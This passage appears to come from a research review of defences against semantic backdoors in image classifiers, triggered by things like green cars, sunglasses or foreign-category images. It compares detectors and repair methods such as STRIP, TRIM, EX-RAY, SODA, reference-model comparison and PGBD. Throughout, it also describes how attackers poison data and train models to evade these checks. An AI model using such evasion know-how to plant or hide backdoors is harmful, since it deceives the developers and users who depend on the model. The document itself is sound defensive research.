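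STRIP also has trouble with some artificial triggers. *MISA* (2021) shows that in some traffic-sign and clothing models, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap so much that no threshold separates them. Triggers in the main part of the image could even produce higher entropy than clean images, whereas STRIP detects triggered images by their low entropy. Semantic triggers are often in the main part too, because many are features of the object itself.

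Xu and colleagues found a similar overlap for GCB, their label-only attack. They suggest that ordinary images already contain the trigger feature at various strengths, so images with and without the trigger behave alike when blended.

### What can a purifier remove?

Input purification is meant to destroy the trigger without requiring knowledge of whether the model has a backdoor. It can cover part of the image, fill a region with content that matches its surroundings (inpainting), or regenerate the whole image with a generative model.

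In an idealised form, regeneration replaces the input x with the image x̂ that maximises

log p(x̂) − c × d(x̂, x).

Here p(x̂) is the probability of x̂ among natural photographs, d is its distance from the input, and c sets how much that distance matters. With invented numbers, suppose that removing a yellow square from a stop sign raises log p by 8 and adds a distance penalty of 3. The purifier removes the square because the gain exceeds the penalty. A green car already looks natural, so repainting it red might raise log p by only 0.5 while adding a penalty of 4, and the purifier would leave it green.

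Covering or inpainting can remove a natural object used as a trigger, but the defender has to find the right region, and the image must still be classifiable without it. A striped wall behind a car meets both conditions because the car is still there after the wall is removed. Green paint on the car doesn't, because removing the painted area removes the car too. Sunglasses are easy to locate, but inpainting has to replace them with made-up eyes, and a face recognition system uses the eyes to identify the person. A sunset effect can't be removed this way because it isn't confined to one region.

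Simpler alterations can fail too. Xu and colleagues applied four kinds to images with the GCB trigger before classification:

| Alteration | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 77.6% | 100% |
| Colour shift | 84.4% | 98.4% |
| Colour shrink (fewer colour values) | 84.9% | 100% |
| Affine change (such as rotating or moving the image) | 84.2% | 99.9% |

All four did more damage to ordinary classification than to the backdoor. Refool's reflections were much less robust to JPEG compression in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

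### Checks on the training data

A developer who has the training set can look for poisoned examples in it. Activation clustering records the network's internal activity on every image with a given label and uses it to divide the images into two groups. If an attacker has stamped a pattern on some of the images, those may form a small, separate group.

Spectral signatures also uses the network's internal activity. For each label, it finds the direction v in which the activity varies most, and gives each image the score

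((h − h̄) · v)²,

where h is the activity for that image and h̄ is the average for the label. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Both checks work best when the poisoned images resemble one another and differ from the rest of the class. If the trigger is a pair of jeans, poisoned photographs of guitars, motorcycles and horses may have little else in common, and may differ from one another as much as from the target class. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that poisoned examples don't have to stand out at all.

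### Jeans, fences and chairs against five defences

In 2022, Wenger and colleagues tested all four of these detection methods on the backdoors they had built from existing photographs. The triggers were jeans, chain-link fences and doormats from ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs from Open Images. They also tested a fifth method, SentiNet, which uses heat maps to show which parts of an image influenced the model's answer.

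| Defence | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Models in which it flagged the target class | 16% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned images it identified | 9.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned images it identified | 65.0% |
| STRIP | Poisoned images it identified | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | Triggered images in which the heat map covered part of the trigger | 56.9% |

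The models had about ten classes, so guessing at random would identify the target class in about 10% of them, and Neural Cleanse did only slightly better. STRIP's 4.0% is also close to chance, since a test that wrongly rejects a few per cent of clean images would reject a similar share of triggered images by chance.

Spectral signatures looks far more successful, but deleting the images it flagged and retraining the model lowered the backdoor's accuracy by only 4% on average. The poison rate helps explain this. With 2,500 ordinary photographs and 625 mislabelled ones, removing 65% of the mislabelled ones leaves about 219. Even if the defence deleted no ordinary photographs, the remaining poison would make up 8% of the data.

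SentiNet's result is a best case because Wenger and colleagues supplied the triggered images and the target class, which the complete method first has to identify. Two of them inspected the heat maps for 25 triggered images per model and counted a success if either saw any part of the trigger highlighted. The success rate ranged from 28.0% for wheels to 82.6% for chairs. The researchers expect the omitted steps to work less well, because SentiNet's design assumes small triggers and a trigger such as a chain-link fence can spread across the whole image.

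The heat maps led Wenger and colleagues to weaken their conclusion slightly. In the preprint, they wrote that physical triggers resist all the defences aimed at digital ones. In the published version, which includes SentiNet, they wrote that physical triggers resist "most" of them.

### Nine defences against GCB

In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested GCB against Neural Cleanse, which gave backdoored and clean models similar scores, all below the threshold of 2. They explain that Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed patch, whereas GCB's generator alters the whole image in a different way each time.

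They also tested nine more recent defences against GCB and eight other attacks. Most of these defences filter the training data, change how the model trains or remove suspicious parts of the network, rather than inverting triggers or purifying inputs. The table shows four of the attacks.

| Attack | Average ASR after defence | Lowest ASR | Defences that left ASR above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 1 of 9 |
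| FLIP (artificial pattern, false labels only) | 53.2% | 17.2% | 5 of 9 |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 55.3% | 10.3% | 5 of 9 |
| GCB | 87.0% | 23.9% | 8 of 9 |

Six of the nine defences left GCB's ASR at 100%. The most effective was MSPC, which looks for training images that keep the same predicted class when it multiplies their pixel values. It reduced GCB's ASR to 23.9% and kept clean accuracy at 91.5%. Multiplying pixel values might make GCB's triggers easier to detect because they are mostly differences in colour.

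Xu and colleagues attribute GCB's resistance to its asymmetric trigger. Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples are easy to separate inside the network. The relabelled photographs show the feature only weakly, so they may not be easy to separate from clean ones.

However, GCB is an imperfect test of semantic triggers, because the 87.0% covers only images altered by the generator, not untouched photographs. A trigger also doesn't have to be meaningful to survive. SIG and FLIP use artificial patterns, and both still worked more than half the time on average. Like GCB, they differ from the small patch with a false label that many defences are designed for.

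### A purifier that removes semantic objects

The strongest evidence that purification can work comes from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*. Their method, TRIM, needs no training data, clean images or access to the model's weights. It only has to submit images to the model and see the answers:

1. A segmentation program divides the image into regions, such as objects and parts of objects.
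2. TRIM sets aside any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, on the assumption that it is the main object or the background.
3. It inpaints each remaining region separately and asks the model to classify the result. If the answer changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious.
4. It inpaints all the suspicious regions together in the original image and uses the model's answer to that version.

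TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has checked, so it can recognise similar ones later. After 1,000 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, only 28% of the regions still needed inpainting.

The tests included VSSC, an attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues that uses an image editor to add an object that suits the scene. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | False positive rate |
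|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 91.6% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 68.5% | 58.9% | 11.0% |
| ZIP | 66.9% | 41.2% | 9.4% |
| FLARE | 80.2% | 35.6% | 8.2% |
| TRIM | 78.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

TRIM reduced the ASR to 5.1%, while the earlier defences left it between 35.6% and 58.9%. A trigger can therefore be a recognisable object that suits the scene and still be removable. TRIM lowered clean accuracy by about 5.4 points, slightly more than FLARE did. Its weakest result was against an artificial trigger that changes with each image, where the ASR fell from 98.1% to 16.3%.

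TRIM succeeds here because it tests whether the model's prediction depends on a region, not whether the region looks natural. A flower beside a dog is easy to test this way because the dog remains when the flower is removed. But the prediction also depends on the dog, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy recognise, and TRIM avoids removing the dog as well mainly because of the size limit.

That limit would cause problems with many other triggers in this literature. A green car that fills a third of the picture is too large to test. If it fills a tenth, TRIM can inpaint it, and the model will probably stop predicting "frog". The ASR would fall, but the model couldn't correctly predict "car" either, because the car would be gone from the image. A low ASR shows only that the model no longer predicts the attacker's label.

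A two-object trigger leads to a similar result. If an image shows a small aeroplane and a small car, and removing either one stops the model from predicting "bird", TRIM would mark and remove both, although removing one would have been enough. If an image instead contains two separate triggers and either is sufficient, inpainting one doesn't change the prediction, so TRIM may mark neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation, although the ASR was only 3.5% in their test with two triggers.

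Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also chose the limit of a quarter by measuring how well their attacks still worked at different settings, which is information a real defender wouldn't have. On the ImageNet pictures, the ASR was about 3% when the limit was 20% or 30% of the image, but more than 10% when the limit was 10% or there was no limit. An attacker who knew the setting could choose a larger trigger, such as a fence or a wall.

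Reconstruction can also be too slow. The inpainting program that the tests used for larger pictures takes nearly six seconds per reconstruction on a powerful graphics card, which is too long for a car approaching a stop sign. A simpler program takes 0.02 seconds, but it spreads the colours of neighbouring pixels into the gap. The tests also include only one semantic trigger, VSSC, whose objects come from an image editor. Real sunglasses, green cars and sunsets would be harder cases. Some newer defences try to detect such triggers by their meaning instead of their size or shape.

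## Which defences are built for semantic triggers, and how well do they work?

A scanner that searches only for small triggers will miss a trigger such as a green car, but one that also searches for large triggers will flag many clean models. This is because a scanner allowed to replace most of a photograph can nearly always find something that changes the prediction, even in a clean model. In one round of the TrojAI competition, the planted patches covered up to 3,200 pixels, and when the scanner ABS searched for triggers of that size, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

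### Does the trigger only imitate the target class?

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these false alarms with *EX-RAY*, which checks whether a trigger found by another scanner merely reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, a small patch with the eyes and beak of a junco, a songbird, made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. That patch is a natural trigger because it consists of junco features.

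Let V be the class of the original images and T the class that the trigger produces. EX-RAY works with the neurons in one hidden layer:

1. Swap the activity of some neurons between images of V and images of T. Find the smallest set of neurons for which the swap makes the network classify V as T and T as V. This gives a mask M₁, with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron.
2. Do the same with images of V and copies of them that contain the trigger. This gives a second mask, M₂.
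3. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂).

Suppose four neurons separate cars from frogs, five account for the trigger, and three are in both groups. If every selected neuron has a value of 1, the overlap is three-quarters of the smaller mask, so with β set to 0.6 the trigger counts as natural. If the groups shared only one neuron, the overlap would be a quarter and the trigger would count as planted. EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other. The swap must work both ways because a trigger can change the prediction by hiding features of V, without adding any of T.

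On TrojAI models with patch triggers from the same round, EX-RAY cut ABS's false alarms from 218 to 19. It also cut the number of the 276 backdoored models that ABS detected from 254 to 198.

The tests on semantic triggers were much smaller. For Lin and colleagues' aeroplane-and-car backdoor, the researchers let ABS change up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. They chose this limit to suit the attack, which a real defender couldn't do. ABS flagged all five backdoored models and all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY kept the five correct detections and cleared 16 of the clean models. In one backdoored model, the trigger for "bird" contained wheels and few bird features. For reflection backdoors, EX-RAY reduced false alarms from 17 to three and again kept all five detections.

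EX-RAY also depends on the scanner finding the right trigger. If the scanner finds a frog's eye when the real trigger is a green car, EX-RAY will correctly classify the eye as a natural feature but wrongly report the model as clean. It can also mistake a planted trigger for a natural feature if the trigger resembles the difference between the classes. In one TrojAI model, for example, the trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes of sign differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white.

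An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can train the model to represent triggered images much like genuine images of the target class. Against the strongest version of this attack that still produced a usable model, EX-RAY could catch the backdoor only by also flagging 65% of clean models. The attack lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%.

### Looking for unusual neurons

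*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents SODA, a method that looks for a class whose score depends on the network's neurons in an unusual way, rather than searching for a trigger. The defender needs the model's weights and a set of clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. These images don't have to include the trigger.

SODA changes one neuron at a time in the last layer before the output. The effect of neuron x on class c is

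CA = |E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)]|, where x′ = ax + b.

Here y_c is the score for class c, E is the average over clean images, and "do" means that the defender sets the neuron's value by hand. With a and b both set to 1, SODA adds 1 to the neuron's existing value. A neuron that responds only to green cars may be inactive on every clean image, so switching it off would have no effect. Adding 1 still shows which classes it influences. If the neurons feed directly into the class scores, adding 1 changes each score by exactly the weight of the connection, so SODA is comparing the sizes of the final layer's weights.

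This gives each class a list of effects, one per neuron. SODA calculates how closely each class's list correlates with the average list for the other classes, and flags a class with an unusually low correlation. In one example, the researchers relabelled eights on a blue background as threes. The correlation was 0.45 for the digit 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine digits.

The median of the ten correlations is 0.68, and the median distance from it is 0.035. The formula that Neural Cleanse uses for mask sizes gives the digit 3 an anomaly index of about 4.4, well above the cut-off of 2. SODA then looks for the class whose clean images give "3" the highest score. This was the digit 8, with an average score of 1.67, followed by 5 with 1.08.

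To repair the model, SODA alters clean eights until the model classifies them as threes. It gives about 100 of these images their original label and retrains only the weights connected to the suspicious neurons.

Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 14 backdoored and seven clean models. The triggers included green cars, cars in front of striped walls, plaid shirts, and kangaroos on grass. They planted each backdoor by relabelling every training image that contained the trigger feature. SODA identified every backdoor and its original and target classes, with no false alarms. Its repair reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to zero and lowered average clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

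The ASR of zero is less certain than it looks because these triggers are rare, which leaves few images to test on. The reported changes in ASR for green cars are all close to multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the test used seven cars. A repaired model that still misclassified 35% of green cars would classify all seven correctly about one time in twenty.

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, a more recent scanner that also looks for small triggers, didn't correctly identify any of the 14 backdoors. EX-RAY gave nine of the backdoored models a probability above 60% of having a backdoor, including all four with green-car or striped-wall triggers. It gave the other five and all the clean models less than 50%. DFR, which removes spurious correlations by retraining the last layer, lowered the ASR to below 15% in only four models. This is direct evidence that a repair for accidental correlations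 doesn't reliably remove planted semantic triggers.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the network to make its last-layer activity more uniform. SODA missed the backdoor only when this lowered the model's accuracy to 21% or less.

### Searching among features instead of pixels

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a sunset effect may change different pixels in every image but produce similar activity in certain neurons. Their method, FeatureRE, therefore still uses trigger inversion but searches for a mask and pattern among the neurons of a hidden layer. It also trains a small network, F, to alter ordinary images so that they produce this activity.

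The search requires the altered image F(x) to stay close to the original x, the selected neurons to respond nearly the same way to all altered images, and the mask to select only a small part of the layer's activity. If the resulting trigger sends more than 80% of images to the target class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. To remove it, the defender reverses the sign of the selected neurons' activity.

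FeatureRE had an average detection accuracy of 93% and reduced the ASR to 0.26%. The tests covered four datasets and attacks that used patches, a photo filter, slight warping and other image changes, but none used ordinary objects as triggers. FeatureRE searches each pair of classes separately, so it could in principle look for a change that turns only cars into frogs. Repainting a car might satisfy the limit on F(x), but adding a second object to the scene probably would not.

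Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNICORN* that inversion methods fail when they assume the wrong form of trigger. Their single framework searches for triggers defined in several spaces, such as pixels and internal features.

A more recent method simplifies the search. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, calculate the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would send every clean image to a given class. For class k, they minimise ½‖s‖² while requiring

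(wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i,

where s is the shift, hᵢ is the layer's activity for image i, and w contains each class's weights. They leave out the constant terms in the class scores here. An unusually small shift marks the target class. The defender then retrains the model to give correct answers even after the shift.

This calculation doesn't require the altered pixels to form a small patch. But the researchers expect a small internal shift because attackers keep triggers faint to hide them. A green car goes unnoticed because it is ordinary, so the shift it causes could be large. The shift they expect also has to work on every image, whereas a green-car backdoor only has to work on cars.

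### Comparing a model with clean copies

The mystery-shopping method of Berta and colleagues makes the fewest assumptions about the trigger but requires the most information. The consumer-protection authority that orders a model from a company must know the clean data and the training recipe, including the network's design. The authority can't detect a backdoor just by training its own copy and looking for differences, because two clean models also differ due to random starting weights and variations in parallel computing.

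The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models. It creates each poisoned model by adding photographs from an unrelated category to one class. It doesn't need to guess which category the company might use.

Next, it shows the same images to the suspect model and a clean reference model. For each image, it compares their lists of class scores, z₁ and z₂, by cosine distance:

1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

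If the scores are (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0), the distance is zero because the proportions are the same. For (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0), it is 1 − 8/17, or about 0.53. The distance between the two models is the standard deviation of these distances over all the images. The suspect's final score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and a high score suggests a backdoor.

The authority uses the reference models to decide what counts as high. It chooses the threshold with the largest value of Youden's J:

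J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the threshold flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it clears. If the threshold classifies 13 of 14 models correctly in each group, both rates are 0.93 and J is 0.86. A perfect detector has a J of 1, and guessing gives an average J of 0. Labelling every model as poisoned also gives a J of 0, because it flags all the poisoned models but clears none of the clean ones.

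Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models with a threshold set on the other 27. The table gives the resulting J for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. SCALE-UP, one of the other detectors, checks whether predictions stay the same when an image's pixel values are multiplied.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
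|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reference models, generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.64 | – | – |
| EX-RAY, best version | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The authority sets the training recipe, so it can require adversarial training. At the strengths shown, adversarial training gave perfect detection (J = 1.00) on both datasets, but stronger adversarial training on Imagenette lowered J to 0.86. With only 28 models, the 95% lower confidence bound is 0.80 for a J of 1.00 and 0.58 for a J of 0.86. The results may also be slightly optimistic because the distance measure was chosen after comparing many options on these same models.

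Other tasks were harder. With ordinary training and test images, J was 0.43 for dog breeds and 0.50 for faces. Other sets of images raised these values to 0.79 and 0.71, so an authority would need to choose the images carefully for each task.

### A company that knows the test

A dishonest company could train the backdoored model to imitate a clean one. In Berta and colleagues' version of this attack, the company first trains a clean model, then starts from its weights and minimises

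α × (ordinary error) + (1 − α) × (cosine distance from the clean model).

The second part applies only to the clean training images. A lower α makes the two models more alike, but tends to weaken the backdoor.

Generated images detected this attack better than test images did. To make them, the authority looks for internal activity that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that differs from the activity of a real member of that class. It then trains a generator to make images that produce this activity. When the company had poisoned the "horse" class with pictures of fruit and vegetables, some of the images generated for that class looked like fruit.

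The hardest test combined 10 ordinary backdoored models, 15 backdoored models that imitated clean ones, and 25 clean models. With 180 reference models, J was 0.72 for generated images and 0.48 for test images, or 43 and 37 correct decisions out of 50. EX-RAY scored 0.08 at best and K-Arm scored zero. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might still escape detection.

The method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse the reference models while the task remains secret. It can't test a model that a company trained on private data. A company that trained for fewer rounds than agreed might also fail the test without having planted a backdoor. A company that recognised the authority's order could deliver a clean model and put backdoors in the models it sold to other customers.

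### Why SODA did well in one study and badly in the other

SODA made no mistakes on Sun and colleagues' 21 models but had a J of 0.07 on Berta and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 models. It did worse there despite more lenient scoring, since Berta and colleagues only counted whether it reported a backdoor, while Sun and colleagues required it to identify the original and target classes. Berta and colleagues also tried the settings recommended in SODA's published code and reported the best result.

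The kind of backdoor probably explains much of the difference. A model that labels green cars as frogs still has to recognise other cars, so some neurons must override the evidence from wheels and windows. This may give "frog" the unusual pattern that SODA tests for. A model that labels fish as trucks can simply extend the truck class, because its ordinary task contains no fish. SODA also has no original class to find in that case. EX-RAY showed a similar drop, from nine correct detections out of 14 in Sun and colleagues' tests to a J of 0.21 or less in the other study.

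SODA's performance also depends on how the model was trained. On the same kind of foreign-category backdoor, its J rose to 0.64 after strong adversarial training, but only to 0.14 after weaker adversarial training. SODA also relies on one class standing out from the rest. When Berta and colleagues poisoned all ten classes of CIFAR-10, SODA's J was at most 0.21, while the comparison with reference models scored 1.00 on test images.

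Neither study compares the two methods on green cars. A green-car backdoor changes the model's answer on very few ordinary images, so the distance from a clean model might be small when measured on test images. Generated images might show a larger distance if they happened to include green cars labelled as frogs.

### Pulling images back from the target class

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Amula, Samavedam et al., 2025) repairs a model suspected of having a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. The method requires the model's weights and a small set of clean images, typically about 5% of the training data.

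The method, PGBD, calculates a prototype for each class, which is roughly the network's average internal activity for images of that class. The direction from an image's correct class to the target class is V = P_t − P_c, where P_c and P_t are the prototypes of the correct and target classes. PGBD retrains the network with a penalty proportional to the cosine of the angle between h − P_c and V, where h is the network's activity for the image. The penalty is therefore high when h is shifted from P_c towards the target class.

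Suppose the "car" prototype is at (0, 0) and the "frog" prototype is at (4, 0). An image of a car at (3, 1) has a cosine of about 0.95, so the penalty pushes it away from "frog". An image at (0, 2) has a cosine of zero, because it is offset from the "car" prototype at right angles to the direction of "frog". The method relies on triggered images moving roughly towards the target class, but they don't have to form a separate group.

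Amula and colleagues tested PGBD on networks that recognised ten celebrities. The three triggers were real sunglasses, tattoos added with a photo app, and masks added with the same app. The last two columns give results for a version of PGBD that treats each class in turn as the possible target.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | ASR before | Clean accuracy, PGBD | ASR, PGBD | Clean accuracy, all classes | ASR, all classes |
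|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 93.3% | 86.2% | 71.7% | 5.0% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
| Tattoo | 78.4% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 2.4% | 74.3% | 3.8% |
| Mask | 69.2% | 99.7% | 63.5% | 3.3% | 54.0% | 0.4% |

PGBD almost completely removed all three backdoors, but after it removed the sunglasses backdoor, the network misidentified more than a quarter of ordinary faces. In the same test, an older method, FT-SAM, kept clean accuracy at 89.4% but left the ASR at 26.0%. Amula and colleagues rank PGBD higher because their combined score gives equal weight to the relative changes in ASR and clean accuracy. A company that uses the network to open doors might give clean accuracy more weight and prefer FT-SAM.

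To use the standard version, a developer must also know the target class. Amula and colleagues suggest finding it with Neural Cleanse, but Neural Cleanse didn't find the right class for any of Sun and colleagues' semantic backdoors. The all-classes version doesn't require the target class, so its larger losses of accuracy are probably a better guide to what a developer should expect. Amula and colleagues describe PGBD as the first successful defence against semantic attacks, although SODA appeared the year before.

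Abbasi and colleagues note that defences aimed at semantic triggers often need access to training, extra knowledge about what images mean, or a lot of computing power. They expect these defences to work less well against attackers who hide the trigger within normal variation, and recommend combining them with checks on the training data. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. They advise organisations to check where their data and models came from as well as test the finished model.

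### Independent labels and tests on subgroups

An obvious check is to have several people label each image and keep the majority answer. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the annotators and the developer randomly assigns three to each image. The chance that the attacker controls at least two of them is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If the attacker wanted to label 27 green cars as frogs, the false label would win on fewer than one of them on average. If the attacker controlled a third of the annotators, it would win on about seven. Both estimates hold only if the annotators are independent, since three employees of the same dishonest contractor could all give the false label.

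This check suits green cars and fish because a person can see that the label is wrong. It can't catch clean-label poisoning, and it triples the amount of labelling. A developer could save money by rechecking only some images, but might then miss most of a small attack. Label-cleaning programs can help choose which images to recheck.

Developers can also measure accuracy separately for groups such as green cars, cars at night and people in sunglasses. Suppose a test set has 500 such groups with ten images each. If a clean model is 93% accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one group has seven or more errors is less than one in a thousand. If a group's shared feature is a trigger that works 90% of the time, that group will almost always have seven or more errors. Real models make more errors on some kinds of image than others, so a developer would still need to inspect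 the groups with many errors.

A test that groups cars by colour won't reveal a backdoor that responds to the wall behind them. Tests on subgroups of the model's own classes also can't reveal that it labels fish as trucks if fish aren't one of those classes, so the developer would have to include images from outside the task.

The studies of EX-RAY, SODA and the other methods above test finished models, not annotation procedures. The support for independent labels and subgroup tests therefore comes mainly from these calculations, and a trial with real annotators could give different results.

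| Defence | What the defender needs | Triggers tested |
|---|---|---|
| EX-RAY | Model weights, a few clean images per class, another scanner | Patches, photo filters, two-object combinations, reflections, rare subgroups such as green cars, foreign categories |
| SODA | Model weights, clean images equal to 5% of the training set | Rare subgroups such as green cars, foreign categories |
| FeatureRE | Model weights, a small set of clean images from every class | Patches, photo filters, warping and other altered images |
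| Comparison with reference models | All the clean training data, the training recipe, computing power to train 28 models | Foreign categories |
| PGBD | Model weights, clean images equal to about 5% of the training set, the target class (except in the all-classes version) | Real sunglasses, tattoos and masks added by an app, artificial patterns |
| Independent labels | Several unconnected annotators for each image | None in these studies |
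| Subgroup tests | Correctly labelled test images with recorded attributes | None in these studies |
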